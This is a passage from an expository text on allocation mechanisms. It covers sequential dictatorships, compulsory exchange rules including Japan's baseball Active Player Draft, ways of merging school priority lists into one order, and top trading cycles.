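Feng and Coreno prove that a rule is non-wasteful, strategy-proof and non-bossy and satisfies pairwise tie-breaking if and only if it is a sequential dictatorship. The theorem doesn't assume efficiency, which follows from the other conditions. To see how, suppose a rule gave b to Ann, c to Ben and a to Cal in the running example, although Ann and Cal would both gain by swapping:

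1. If Ann reported b, a, c, she would still get b, because otherwise an agent with that ranking could gain by reporting a, b, c. By non-bossiness, Cal would still get a. Ann and Cal would now share the ranking b, a, c, and Ann would do better.
2. If Cal reported a, b, c instead, he would still get a and Ann would still get b, by the same argument. They would now share the ranking a, b, c, and Cal would do better.

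Ben's report is the same in both cases, so the rule violates pairwise tie-breaking.

To find the order behind such a rule, Feng and Coreno suppose that all agents still without an object report the same ranking. The agent who gets the best remaining object must be next, and pairwise tie-breaking ensures that this agent is the same whatever the shared ranking is.

The other trading rules no longer qualify when agents can take several objects. Pápai proved in 2001 that when agents may take any number of objects, sequential dictatorships are the only efficient and group strategy-proof rules. Under these rules, each agent takes her favourite bundle in a single turn. Lars Ehlers and Bettina Klaus reached a similar result in 2003, and found that the order must be fixed if extra objects must never leave anyone worse off. Root and Ahn extend the result to any limit of two or more objects per agent,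 and to assigning roommates, where the agents choose one another.

Their theorem for two agents helps to explain why. When the two agents' favourites conflict, an efficient and strategy-proof rule lets one of them win and gives the other the best of what is compatible with that. If one agent wants the same thing in two different conflicts, the same agent must win both. Suppose Ann and Ben can take one object each, either a or b. They conflict if both want a or if both want b. Neither agent wants the same thing in both conflicts, so Ann can win a and Ben can win b, as if each owned one. But if they can take both objects, a series of other conflicts links these two:

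| Ann wants | Ben wants |
|---|---|
| a | a |
| a | a and b |
| a and b | a and b |
| b | a and b |
| b | b |

Only one agent's wish changes from each row to the next, so whoever wins in the first row must win in all of them.

### When everyone has to swap

Some organizations require everyone to swap. Japanese prefectures rotate teachers among schools, for example, and several countries rotate civil servants to prevent corruption. Kitahara and Uno (2025), in *Complete Exchange Mechanisms*, study divisions that each start with one worker and must end up with a different one. The divisions are the agents and the workers are the objects, so the workers' own preferences aren't considered. This requirement to swap can conflict with ordinary efficiency, because if every division likes its own worker best, the only efficient allocation leaves everybody in place.

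Compulsory exchange also gives a division little reason to train its worker, since another division will get the benefit. Kitahara and Uno therefore look for rules that respect improvement. Under such a rule, a division never ends up worse off if other divisions rank its worker higher and nothing else changes.

They propose two rules that split the divisions into groups, each of which picks from a separate set of workers. Each group's set contains as many workers as the group has divisions, and none of the group's own workers. Such sets exist for a given grouping if and only if no group contains more than half of the divisions. An allocation is efficient within the partition if no group could redistribute its set of workers so that one of its divisions gained and none lost.

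In Kitahara and Uno's example, divisions A1, A2 and A3 own workers a1, a2 and a3 and pick from b1, b2 and b3. Divisions B1, B2 and B3 own b1, b2 and b3 and pick from a1, a2 and a3. All six divisions rank the workers a2, a1, a3, b1, b2, b3, and the starting order is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3.

In Chain Serial Dictatorship, the owner of the worker just chosen picks next. If that owner has already picked, the turn goes to the first division in the starting order that hasn't:

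1. A1 takes b1, so B1 is next.
2. B1 takes a2, so A2 is next.
3. A2 takes b2, so B2 is next.
4. B2 takes a1. A1 has already picked, so A3 is next.
5. A3 takes b3, so B3 is next.
6. B3 takes a3.

Two-Stage Serial Dictatorship begins with nominations, which determine the final order:

1. In the starting order, each division nominates its favourite worker from its group's set, leaving out those already nominated. A1, A2 and A3 nominate b1, b2 and b3, and then B1, B2 and B3 nominate a2, a1 and a3.
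2. The divisions pick in the order in which others nominated their workers. In group A, A2 takes b1, A1 takes b2 and A3 takes b3. In group B, B1 takes a2, B2 takes a1 and B3 takes a3.

A2 picks first in its group and prefers b1, so A1 and A2 get different workers under the two rules. Kitahara and Uno instead give b2 to A2 in the second stage and conclude that the two rules agree in this example.

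The rules also differ in how much they reward a division for its worker. Suppose A3 trains a3 so well that every other division now ranks a3 first:

| | Chain | Two-stage | Chain, after training | Two-stage, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 gets | b1 | b2 | b1 | b3 |
| A2 gets | b2 | b1 | b3 | b2 |
| A3 gets | b3 | b3 | b2 | b1 |

A3 gains under both rules, but more under the two-stage rule. Under the chain rule, A1 picks first even if its worker is poor, so it has no reason to train anyone. Kitahara and Uno recommend the two-stage rule for rotating teachers because a school that trains a sought-after teacher then gets an earlier pick of replacements. Many Japanese prefectures already divide their schools into transfer blocks, which could serve as the groups.

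### How the groups protect the nominations

Both rules are strategy-proof, respect improvement and are efficient within the partition. They respect improvement because other divisions choose or nominate an improved worker no later than before, which can move its owner forward in the order but never back.

The groups make the two-stage rule strategy-proof. A1's nomination can affect what A2 and A3 nominate, because they can't repeat it. But all three nominate workers from group B, so A1's nomination doesn't affect when a1 is nominated, which determines A1's turn. If all the divisions nominated from a single pool, A1 could nominate a worker that A2 wanted, and A2 might then nominate a1 instead, moving A1 up the order.

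Kitahara and Uno leave manipulation by groups of divisions for later work. No group can manipulate the chain rule, because its order depends only on earlier picks, as in a sequential dictatorship. A group can sometimes manipulate the two-stage rule, as an example with four divisions shows. In it, A1 and A2 both prefer b2 to b1, B1 and B2 both prefer a2 to a1, and the divisions nominate in the order A1, A2, B1, B2.

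A1 nominates b2, which lets B2 pick before B1 and take a2. B1 nominates a2, which puts A2 ahead of A1, but B1 ends up with a1. If B1 pretended to prefer a1, it would nominate a1 and put A1 ahead of A2. B1 would still get a1, while A1 would get b2 instead of b1. A1 therefore has a reason to offer B1 something in return for nominating a1.

### What compulsory exchange rules can't combine

The groups also rule out some good exchanges. If A1 and A2 want each other's workers, and so do B1 and B2, all four would be happiest swapping within their own groups, but the partition forbids it. With three divisions, each group can contain only one division, so no division has any choice.

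A planner might therefore prefer an exchange-efficient rule. Under such a rule, no other allocation that gives every division a new worker would make some division better off and none worse off. Kitahara and Uno show that with three divisions, no exchange-efficient rule respects improvement.

Suppose the divisions are X, Y and Z and their workers are x, y and z. Only two complete exchanges are possible:

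| | X gets | Y gets | Z gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | y | z | x |
| Anticlockwise | z | x | y |

If all three divisions prefer the clockwise exchange, an exchange-efficient rule must choose it. Suppose Z then ranks y above x instead. Y's worker has improved and Y still prefers clockwise, so a rule that respects improvement can't switch to anticlockwise. The same argument applies whichever division changes its ranking, and also when all three start out preferring anticlockwise, so the rule must always choose the exchange that most divisions prefer.

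But majority voting doesn't respect improvement. Suppose X and Y prefer clockwise and Z prefers anticlockwise, so that clockwise wins and X gets y. Now suppose Y comes to rank x above z. X's worker has improved, but the change gives anticlockwise a majority, so X gets z instead of y.

Kitahara and Uno prove that, with four divisions, no rule can be exchange-efficient, be strategy-proof and respect improvement. Whether a rule can do all three with five or more divisions is an open question. A planner who gives up respect for improvement can have the other two by moving each worker to the next division in a fixed circle and then letting the divisions trade in loops, as long as none takes its original worker back.

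### Japan's Active Player Draft

Nippon Professional Baseball, Japan's top league, has run a compulsory exchange since 2022. Its Active Player Draft aims to move players who get few chances at their current clubs. The next one is on 9 December 2026, according to J-CAST ニュース's *現役ドラフトどうなる？* (2026). Karasawa (2025), in *2025 NPB Active Player Draft Concludes*, describes the rules used in December 2025:

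1. Each of the 12 clubs lists at least two of its players.
2. Each club votes for one player it would like to acquire.
3. The club with the most votes for its players picks first and must take the player it voted for. The waiver order from the amateur draft settles ties.
4. The club that has just lost a player picks next. It must also take the player it voted for, unless he is no longer available. Clubs can't take players from a club that has already lost one.
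5. This continues until every club has made one pick.

Foreign players and those eligible for free agency can't take part. Baseball Reference's *NPB Active draft* adds that players earning more than 50 million yen are excluded, except that each club may list one earning between 50 and 100 million.

Kitahara and Uno describe two more rules. If the club that has just lost a player has already picked, the turn goes to the club with the most votes among those that haven't. When only two clubs remain, the one whose turn it is must take the other's player, so that neither ends up with its own player.

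Under these rules, the clubs always form closed loops, because a chain of picks ends only when a club takes a player from the club that started it. In 2025, three pairs of clubs swapped players and the other six clubs formed a single loop.

The second round is optional, and clubs can join it just to let a player go. Since 2025, clubs have been able to submit a ranked list of players for this round, marking whether they want each one unconditionally or only if their roster stays the same size. Unconditional requests take priority, and the reverse of the first-round order settles any remaining ties. A club therefore has a reason to mark a conditional request as unconditional, at the risk of ending up with one player too many. No club made a second-round pick in 2025.

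#### Efficiency and manipulation

Kitahara and Uno find that the first round, with one listed player per club, is exchange-efficient for three or more clubs. Each club takes its favourite available player except when two clubs remain. In that case, the only alternative would leave a club with its own player.

With three clubs, the draft always produces the exchange that the majority prefers. Nobody gains by voting for the worse of two options, so the draft is strategy-proof, as the economist Umenishi showed in 2025. But it doesn't respect improvement, for the reason given above, so a club that lists a more attractive player can get a worse one in return. Kitahara and Uno prove that this is also true with more than three clubs.

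With four or more clubs, the draft isn't strategy-proof either. In Kitahara and Uno's counterexample, based on one by Umenishi, clubs P, Q, R and S list players p, q, r and s respectively. P most wants q, Q most wants r, and S most wants p. R ranks the other clubs' players in the order p, q, s.

| | R votes for p (honest) | R votes for q |
|---|---|---|
| Player with most votes | p | q |
| First pick | P takes q | Q takes r |
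| Second pick | Q takes r | R takes q |
| Third pick | R must take s | P must take s |
| Fourth pick | S takes p | S takes p |
| R gets | Third choice | Second choice |

If R votes honestly, it picks third. It would like to take p, but that would leave S with its own player. By voting for q, R helps Q pick first. Q then takes r, so R picks second, while q is still available.

To vote like this, R needs a good idea of how the others will vote. The votes are secret, and with 12 clubs and at least 24 listed players, a club would struggle to predict the whole chain. The failure to respect improvement may be a bigger problem, since clubs can take it into account when they decide whom to list.

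#### Would another rule attract better players?

Friday Digital's *Leagues Consider Reforms as Draft Timing and Structure Face Backlash* quotes an official at one club who thinks other clubs use the draft to get rid of troublesome players. An official at another club wants to move the draft from December to June or July. Clubs now have to keep players they would otherwise release in November so that they have candidates for the draft.

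These are the views of a few anonymous officials, and the order of picks may not be the cause. Even a rule that respects improvement ensures only that a club won't get a worse player in return for listing a better one. The club still loses the better player, and what it gains may not make up for that.

Kitahara and Uno propose replacing the current draft with the chain rule, using Japan's two leagues as the groups. Clubs would pick only from the other league, in an order that starts with a weak club. The new draft would be strategy-proof and respect improvement, but eight of the 12 transfers in 2025 were within a league and would have been impossible.

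Kitahara and Uno consider the ban on such transfers an advantage, because they think players who stay in the same league often struggle. They cite a blog post about pitchers for this. Two of the successes Karasawa mentions, Seiya Hosokawa and Shun Mizutani, moved within their leagues.

Their proposal would also drop the votes, so the club at the top of the starting order would pick first no matter which player it listed. The two-stage rule would keep more of the reward for listing a popular player, but clubs in different leagues might then trade nominations.

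## Merging the objects' priorities into one order

Priorities give the planner a separate order of the agents for each object, but a serial dictatorship can follow only one. In the Boston system that Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez described in 2003, each school gave first priority to children who lived within walking distance and had a sibling there, then to other children with a sibling there, then to other children within walking distance, and then to everyone else. A lottery ordered the children within each group. A girl with a brother at a school across town could therefore be near the top of that school's list and near the bottom of most others.

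Any single order contradicts some of these lists. If the order puts Ann ahead of Ben but a school ranks Ben above Ann, Ann may take the school's last seat and leave Ben with justified envy. The planner can't rule this out but can look for an order that makes it rare.

### Why efficiency and priorities conflict

A planner who gives up the single order can avoid justified envy. Under deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962, agents apply for objects in the order they rank them, as in immediate acceptance, but assignments stay provisional until the end. The applicant with the highest priority holds the object, and the others apply for their next choices, where they may displace someone with lower priority. An agent loses an object only to someone with higher priority for it, so no envy is justified. The rule is also strategy-proof, and no other allocation without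 justified envy is better for any agent.

It isn't always efficient, though. Take Ann (a, b, c), Ben (a, c, b) and Cal (b, a, c) again, with the priorities Cal, Ben, Ann for a and Ann, Cal, Ben for b:

1. Ann and Ben apply for a, and Cal applies for b. Ben holds a because he has higher priority than Ann.
2. Ann applies for b and displaces Cal.
3. Cal applies for a and displaces Ben.
4. Ben applies for c, which is free.

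Ann ends up with b and Cal with a, and both would rather swap. Ben applied for a, which set off the chain of rejections that pushed each of them to a second choice, and he lost a anyway. He gets c whether or not they swap. But if they do, Ann gets a, even though Ben has higher priority for it. The planner can respect his priority only by blocking a swap that would help Ann and Cal without harming him.

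Ergin (2002), in *Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities*, identified the priorities that make such conflicts possible. When every object is a single seat, they are those that contain a cycle of three agents and two objects. One object's list has the first agent above the second and the second above the third, while the other object's list has the third above the first. In the example, Cal is above Ben and Ben above Ann for a, but Ann is above Cal for b. Priorities without cycles are called acyclic. Klaus and Klijn (2006), in *Fair and Efficient Student Placement with Couples*, summarize Ergin's theorem: a rule that is always efficient and free of justified envy exists if and only if the priorities are acyclic. They also show that acyclicity is no longer enough when couples apply together. Narita (2021), in *Comment on “Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities”*,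 found two errors in Ergin's proof but gave a new proof, so the theorem holds.

When each object has one seat, Ergin's acyclicity condition holds only if the objects' priority lists are already almost the same. If two lists disagree about a pair of agents, no other agent may stand between those two on either list. Acyclic priorities are therefore a single order in which some agents swap places with one particular neighbour from object to object. With three agents and three objects, 42 of the 216 possible sets of lists are acyclic. With ten agents, two lists drawn at random satisfy the condition about once in 41,000 draws.

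The condition is easier to meet when objects have extra seats, because a cycle then creates a conflict only if enough other agents with high priority can fill the remaining seats. The size of the conflict also varies in practice. Cantillon, Chen and Pereyra (2022) found that deferred acceptance with schools making the offers was nearly efficient in the elementary schools of Ghent, Belgium.

### What the order may depend on

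If the planner could rely on the agents' rankings, she would have an easy way to limit justified envy. Hamdan suggests looking for an agent who has the highest priority among the remaining agents for her favourite remaining object. If that agent picks next, nobody can have a better claim to what she takes.

But this method rewards lying. Suppose the planner uses it with the priorities above and calls Ben whenever no such agent exists. At the start, no agent has the highest priority for their favourite object, because Ann and Ben want a, for which Cal has the highest priority, and Cal wants b, for which Ann does. So Ben takes a. Ann then takes b, for which she has the highest priority, and Cal is left with c. If Cal claims that a is his favourite, he picks first and gets a, his second choice, instead of c, his last.

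An order computed from priorities avoids this problem as long as the priorities are fixed by law, as a school's are. Hamdan contrasts this with college admissions, where the list expresses the college's own preferences and the college could misreport it. Families can influence school priorities somewhat by moving house, but that is far harder than filling in a form differently.

The planner can also use beliefs about what the agents want, provided that these come from something other than the agents' current reports, such as last year's applications. Hamdan's planner takes the probability of each set of rankings as given and looks for the order with the lowest expected number of cases of justified envy.

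### From justified envy to the Kemeny ranking

An agent can envy only earlier agents, so Hamdan counts the pairs of positions t < t′ where the agent at t′ has justified envy of the agent at t.

His main theorem assumes that there are as many agents as objects, one seat per object, and a single ranking that all the agents share. The planner doesn't know this ranking and considers every possibility equally likely. The proof has four steps:

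1. Since everyone agrees on which objects are better, each agent envies everyone who picked before her. Envy is certain, and only its justification is in doubt.
2. The agent at position t takes the t-th object in the shared ranking. With n objects, this is any given object with probability 1/n.
3. For each pair of positions, the chance of justified envy is therefore the number of objects that put the later agent above the earlier one, divided by n.
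4. Adding up over all pairs gives the total number of disagreements between the order and the priority lists, divided by n.

The expected number is (1/n) Σ D(s), where D(s) is the number of pairs of agents that the order and object s's priority list rank oppositely. The best order has the fewest total disagreements, which makes it by definition the Kemeny ranking of the priority lists. John Kemeny proposed this ranking in 1959 to find a consensus among rankings, and Hamdan appears to be the first to connect it with the allocation of objects.

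### Six ways to merge five lists

Hamdan illustrates the choice with five agents, numbered 1 to 5, and five objects:

| Object | Priority, highest first |
|---|---|
| a | 1, 4, 3, 2, 5 |
| b | 5, 1, 3, 4, 2 |
| c | 2, 3, 4, 1, 5 |
| d | 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| e | 4, 2, 1, 5, 3 |

The next table gives the number of objects that rank the agent in the row above the agent in the column.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
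|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 3 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | – | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | – | 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | 5 |

Each of the ten pairs of agents appears on five lists, which makes 50 comparisons. No order can follow the majority on every pair, because most lists rank agent 2 above agent 1, agent 1 above agent 4, and agent 4 above agent 2. Following every majority would have contradicted only 17 comparisons. Overruling the three objects that rank 4 above 2 gives the order 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, which contradicts 18. No other order contradicts so few, because overruling any other single majority leaves a cycle.

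Five other well-known voting methods give five other orders. Ties go to the agent with the lower number.

| Method | How it builds the order | Result | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Fewest disagreements | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 18 |
| Plurality | Puts the agent with the most first places at the top, removes her and repeats | 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 | 19 |
| Copeland | Sorts agents by the number of others they beat by majority | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 19 |
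| Coombs | Puts the agent with the most last places at the bottom, removes her and repeats | 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 | 19 |
| Borda | Sorts agents by their totals in the table above | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 20 |
| Instant runoff | Puts the agent with the fewest first places at the bottom, removes her and repeats | 2, 1, 4, 5, 3 | 20 |

Under Hamdan's assumptions, the Kemeny order leaves an average of 18/5 = 3.6 cases of justified envy out of ten cases of envy in all. The other merged orders leave 3.8 or 4. A random order contradicts half of the comparisons on average, so it leaves 5. In this example, most of the benefit comes from using the priorities at all, and the choice of method adds much less.

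### When the planner knows which objects are popular

If the agents share a ranking of the objects and the planner has some idea of what it is, the priority lists of popular objects should count most near the top of the order, since early agents are likely to take those objects. Hamdan proves that the best order is then a weighted Kemeny ranking. When the order puts the agent in position t ahead of someone whom an object's list ranks above her, that disagreement is weighted in proportion to the probability that the object is t-th in the shared ranking.

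In the extreme case, the planner knows the shared ranking exactly. She goes through the objects from best to worst and gives each turn to the remaining agent with the highest priority for the next object. This eliminates justified envy. If everyone ranks the five objects a, b, c, d, e, the agents pick in the order 1, 5, 2, 3, 4. The Kemeny order would leave four cases of justified envy.

Agent 5 has moved from last place to second because b is now the second object picked and 5 has the highest priority for it. But this order is a poor choice if the planner's information is worthless and every shared ranking is equally likely. It then has 26 disagreements and leaves 5.2 cases on average, slightly more than a random order.

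### When tastes are independent

Agents with different tastes don't always envy those who picked before them, so the planner has to account for the chance that a disagreement leads to envy. Hamdan considers n agents who rank n objects independently, with every ranking equally likely. Each agent is equally likely to end up with each object, whatever her position, but the probability that the agent at t′ envies the agent at t depends on their positions.

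Let m be the number of objects left at the earlier agent's turn, and d the number of agents who pick between the two. The later agent feels envy if the earlier agent's object is her favourite of those m. She also feels envy if it is her second favourite and someone in between has taken the first, and so on. Hamdan's appendix adds up these possibilities:

(1/m) × Σ C(d, k) × k! / [(m − 1)(m − 2) … (m − k)], for k from 0 to d.

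Here k is the number of objects she likes even better, all of which have gone to agents in between, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of those agents took them. The factor k! counts the ways to divide the k objects among those k agents. The formula in the main text of Hamdan's paper omits k!, so its weights are wrong. For the first and last of four agents, the appendix formula gives (1/4)(1 + 2/3 + 1/3) = 1/2, while the version without k! gives 11/24. Only 1/2 matches the chance worked out earlier for the last of four agents.

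The correct formula simplifies to 1/(n − t′ + 2), the same formula as for any fixed order. The term for k is C(d, k)/C(m − 1, k), and these terms add up to m/(m − d). The probability is therefore 1/(m − d), which equals 1/(n − t′ + 2) because m = n − t + 1 and d = t′ − t − 1.

The weight of a disagreement depends only on the later agent's position. Hamdan describes it as growing with the gap between the two agents, but the gap matters only because a larger one puts the later agent further back. The last agent is just as likely to envy the first agent as to envy the agent immediately before her. With five agents, a disagreement counts 1/5 if the later agent is second, 1/4 if she is third, 1/3 if she is fourth and 1/2 if she is last. The planner should therefore take most care over whom she puts at the back of the order.

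This separates methods that looked equally good before. The table gives the expected number of cases of justified envy in the five-agent example.

| Method | All agents share a ranking | Independent rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 3.6 | 1.25 |
| Copeland | 3.8 | 1.29 |
| Plurality | 3.8 | 1.30 |
| Coombs | 3.8 | 1.31 |
| Borda | 4.0 | 1.34 |
| Instant runoff | 4.0 | 1.53 |
| Random order | 5.0 | 1.85 |

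The Borda and instant runoff orders both have 20 disagreements, but instant runoff puts agent 3 last. Agent 3 is never first on a list but is often second or third, which means that many of the agents placed ahead of it have weaker claims. The unweighted Kemeny order remains the best in this example, although the weights could change that in others.

Hamdan describes the result as covering any distribution of preferences, but he treats the agents as alike in deriving all the weights. If the planner knows that Ann probably wants a and Ben probably wants c, the chance that a disagreement leads to envy depends on who picks when, so the weights change with the order being tested. The planner can still search for the best order, but no longer by merging lists with weights fixed in advance.

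### When objects have several seats

When agents share a ranking, a school with several seats causes no envy until it is full. A disagreement between a later agent and an earlier one therefore matters only if the earlier agent's school fills up before the later agent's turn. Hamdan weights this case by the probability that the earlier agent gets a seat at the school and the school is full by the later agent's turn.

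Suppose four agents share two schools with two seats each. The first two agents take whichever school is more popular, and the last two get the other. Both agents in each pair attend the same school, so their order doesn't matter and the planner only has to decide which two agents go first. Each disagreement over the order of two agents from different pairs has a weight of 1/2.

If the objects have no priorities, every order is equally good, and choosing one at random gives random serial dictatorship. Hamdan therefore regards his rule as a generalization of random serial dictatorship.

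### Finding the order

Hamdan cites a 1989 proof by Bartholdi and colleagues that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, but the problem is manageable when there are few agents. The number of disagreements an agent adds depends on which agents pick before her, but not on their order. A computer can therefore work out the best order for each group of agents from the best orders for smaller groups. With twenty agents, it has to consider about a million groups instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. The same method works for independent tastes, because the weight depends only on the later agent's position.

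For a whole school district, the planner needs an approximation. When agents share a ranking and every ranking is equally likely, Borda's method leaves at most five times as many expected cases as the Kemeny order, and Copeland's at most four times as many. A factor of five may not reassure a planner with thousands of applicants, but these are worst-case bounds. In the five-agent example, Borda's method exceeds the minimum by only 11% and Copeland's by only 6%.

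### Priority dominance

Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Aram Grigoryan proposed a more cautious way to use priorities in 2020. In Hamdan's account, one agent dominates another if she has higher priority for every remaining object. The planner may give the next turn to any agent whom no other agent dominates. Because the remaining objects depend on earlier picks, this is a sequential dictatorship, and agents can't gain by lying.

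Abdulkadiroğlu and Grigoryan compare rules by set inclusion. One rule has less justified envy than another if every agent-object pair involved in justified envy under the first is also involved under the second, whatever the rankings, and the reverse isn't true. By this test, no serial dictatorship has less justified envy than theirs. But the test leaves most pairs of rules unranked, since each rule usually creates some envy that the other avoids.

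Dominance is also rare. In the five-agent example, nobody dominates anyone at the start, so the planner may let agent 5 pick first. If the agents all rank the objects the same way, letting agent 5 go first causes three cases of justified envy on average, compared with 1.6 if agent 2 goes first. The rule becomes more useful once someone has taken b, the only object for which agent 5 has a strong claim. Agents 1, 2 and 4 then dominate agent 5, who has to wait until they have picked.

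Kwon and Shorrer (2023), in *Justified-Envy-Minimal Efficient Mechanisms for Priority-Based Matching*, explain that an allocation is minimal under set inclusion exactly when, for some set of positive weights on the possible complaints, the complaints it causes have the lowest total weight. To find such weights, they put a tiny weight on each complaint that the allocation causes and a huge weight on each of the others. A planner who thinks every complaint is equally serious has no reason to accept those weights.

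### Trading priorities instead of merging them

A planner can also keep the separate lists and let agents trade their places on them. In Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez's version of top trading cycles, agents trade objects in loops, as if each object belonged to the remaining agent with the highest priority for it. If all the objects have the same list, this is a serial dictatorship. With the earlier priorities for Ann, Ben and Cal, Ann has the highest priority for b and wants a, while Cal has the highest priority for a and wants b. They trade, and Ben gets c. Ben has the only justified complaint, which is about a.

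This rule is efficient and strategy-proof. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency, Justified Envy, and Incentives in Priority-Based Matching*, prove that when every object has one seat, no other efficient and strategy-proof rule has less justified envy by set inclusion.

The trade between Ann and Cal shows how the proof works. Suppose another such rule causes no justified envy that top trading cycles avoids. Ann has the highest priority for b, so she must get either b or a, which she prefers. For the same reason, Cal must get a or b. If Ann got b and Cal got a, both would gain by swapping, so an efficient rule must give Ann a and Cal b, as top trading cycles does.

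Strategy-proofness covers the case in which Ann prefers another object to b. If she ranks a, c, b, the other rule could give her c without causing justified envy. But if she reported a, b, c, the rule would have to give her a or b. It can't give her a, because she would then gain from lying, so it gives her b and the argument continues as before.

A merged order fails this test. If two agents each have the higher priority for a different object, the first to pick under a serial dictatorship can take the object for which the second has higher priority. With only two agents, priorities are always acyclic, so top trading cycles or deferred acceptance would be efficient and leave no justified envy. A planner could use one of these rules when priorities are acyclic and the Kemeny order otherwise, which would reduce justified envy without losing efficiency or strategy-proofness. Hamdan's order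 is the best only among single orders fixed before anyone picks.

### How the yardstick changes the verdict

Top trading cycles minimises justified envy by set inclusion, but it doesn't always leave the fewest cases. Add Dee to the example, with the ranking a, d, c, b, and put d last in everyone else's ranking. Let the priority list for a be Cal, Ben, Dee, Ann, and keep Ann and Cal at the top of the list for b. Top trading cycles gives Ann a, Ben c, Cal b and Dee d, so Ben and Dee both have justified envy of Ann. If the agents instead pick in the order Ben, Ann, Cal, Dee, then Ben gets a, Ann b, Cal c and Dee d, and only Cal's envy of Ben is justified. This serial dictatorship therefore leaves fewer cases of justified envy, but neither set of cases contains the other, since Cal has no justified envy under top trading cycles. Counting all envy, justified or not, top trading cycles leaves two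 cases and the serial dictatorship leaves four.

When objects have several seats, the case for top trading cycles weakens even if complaints are compared by set inclusion. In an example from Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, a school with two seats ranks three students 1, 2, 3, and a school with one seat ranks them 2, 3, 1. Student 2 wants the larger school, and the other two want the smaller one. Under top trading cycles, student 2 trades top priority at the smaller school for student 1's top priority at the larger one, although both were already sure of a seat at the larger school. Student 3 then has a complaint, because the smaller school's seat goes to student 1, who has lower priority there. If student 2 took a seat at the larger school without trading, student 3 would get the smaller school and nobody would have a complaint.

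Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues therefore compare average levels of justified envy. If every set of priorities is equally likely, top trading cycles leaves less than random serial dictatorship, however many seats the objects have. Some agents take an object for which they have the highest priority, so nobody can justifiably envy them. Agents who get their objects by trading cause as much justified envy as they would under a random order. The advantage can disappear in large groups when each object has one seat, because most agents then get their objects by trading.

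They also ran both rules on real applications, using the actual school priorities and 100 lottery draws. The New Orleans data cover two grades in 2011–12, and the Boston data cover four school years.

| | New Orleans: top trading cycles | New Orleans: random order | Boston: top trading cycles | Boston: random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,196 | 1,196 | 1,893 | 1,893 |
| Got their first choice | 772 | 777 | 1,240 | 1,236 |
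| Students with justified envy | 158 | 213 | 129 | 280 |
| Pairs of a student and a school | 228 | 308 | 160 | 369 |
| Cases of justified envy | 1,111 | 6,546 | 768 | 3,650 |

In New Orleans, a random order is 35% worse if the planner counts students or pairs, and almost six times as bad if she counts cases. Kwon and Shorrer think the distinction matters to a district that wants to avoid scandals, because a complaint about many children with lower priority is more embarrassing than a complaint about one.

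Deferred acceptance left no justified envy and still gave 762 students in New Orleans and 1,227 in Boston their first choice. The efficient rules gave only slightly more students their first choice. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues did not test an order merged from the schools' priorities, so their figures can't show how much of the gap between a random order and top trading cycles such an order would close.

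The answer changes again if the planner doesn't require strategy-proofness. Kwon and Shorrer show that an adjusted version of deferred acceptance, which Onur Kesten introduced in 2010, is minimal by set inclusion among all efficient rules. It runs deferred acceptance, finalizes the places of agents who hold objects that nobody else has lost out on, and runs the procedure again for the rest. In the running example, Ben's place at c becomes final, and Ann and Cal can then apply for a and b without competition from him. No strategy-proof rule can be minimal in this wider class. Doğan and Ehlers add that efficient improvements on deferred acceptance, which are minimal by set inclusion, need not be minimal when one counts pairs or students.

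### What a merged order can't promise

The Kemeny order minimizes an average, but a planner applies it to one actual set of rankings. In the five-agent example, it leaves no justified envy if everyone ranks the objects c, a, d, e, b. If everyone ranks them b, c, e, a, d, eight of the ten cases of envy are justified. Agent 2 picks first because of its high priority for c and d, but takes b, for which the other four agents all have higher priority. Hamdan leaves two possible remedies for later work: choosing the order with the best worst case, and letting the order depend on earlier picks.

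The example also points to a more basic objection, which is that a merged order turns high priority for one object into an early choice among all of them. Boston's planners rejected top trading cycles in 2005 partly because trading separates priorities from the reasons for granting them, and merging does the same. If a child has priority at a school because her brother goes there, under a merged order that priority can help her get into a different school.

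Merging can also override an agent's priority for an object. Agent 5 has the highest priority for b but picks last, so she gets b only if nobody else takes it. Under deferred acceptance or top trading cycles, the agent with the highest priority for an object always gets that object or one she likes better. No fixed order can guarantee this to two agents who have the highest priority for different objects, because whoever picks first may take the other's object. A merged order therefore suits priorities that express a mild preference about who comes first, but not priorities that families can enforce in court.

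## Picking in rounds when each agent takes several objects

When there are more objects than agents, each agent can take several, and a single order of the agents no longer determines every turn. The planner instead needs a picking sequence, which is a list of turns in which an agent may appear more than once. If Ann and Ben share four objects and have two turns each, there are six possible sequences, from Ann, Ann, Ben, Ben to Ben, Ben, Ann, Ann. Sports leagues use such sequences to distribute the rights to sign new players. Coreno and Balbuzanov (2026), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Draft Rules*, note that each team gets two picks in the draft of the National Basketball Association (NBA) and seven in that of the National Football League. Agents here always take their favourite remaining object, although this is not always in their interest when they have several turns.

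### Comparing bundles

A ranking of single objects doesn't always determine which of two bundles an agent prefers. Suppose Ann ranks four objects a, b, c, d from best to worst. She prefers {a, b} to {c, d}, but she could prefer either {a, d} or {b, c}. If the objects are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1 to her, {a, d} is worth 11 and {b, c} is worth 5. If they are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1, {a, d} is worth 11 and {b, c} is worth 17.

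Economists therefore compare bundles by pairwise dominance. One bundle dominates another for an agent if she can match each object in the second with a different object in the first that she likes at least as much, so a bundle can never dominate a larger one. To check for dominance, she compares the best object in each bundle, then the second-best, and so on. For Ann, {a, c} dominates {b, d}, because a is better than b and c is better than d. Neither {a, d} nor {b, c} dominates the other, because a is better than b but d is worse than c.

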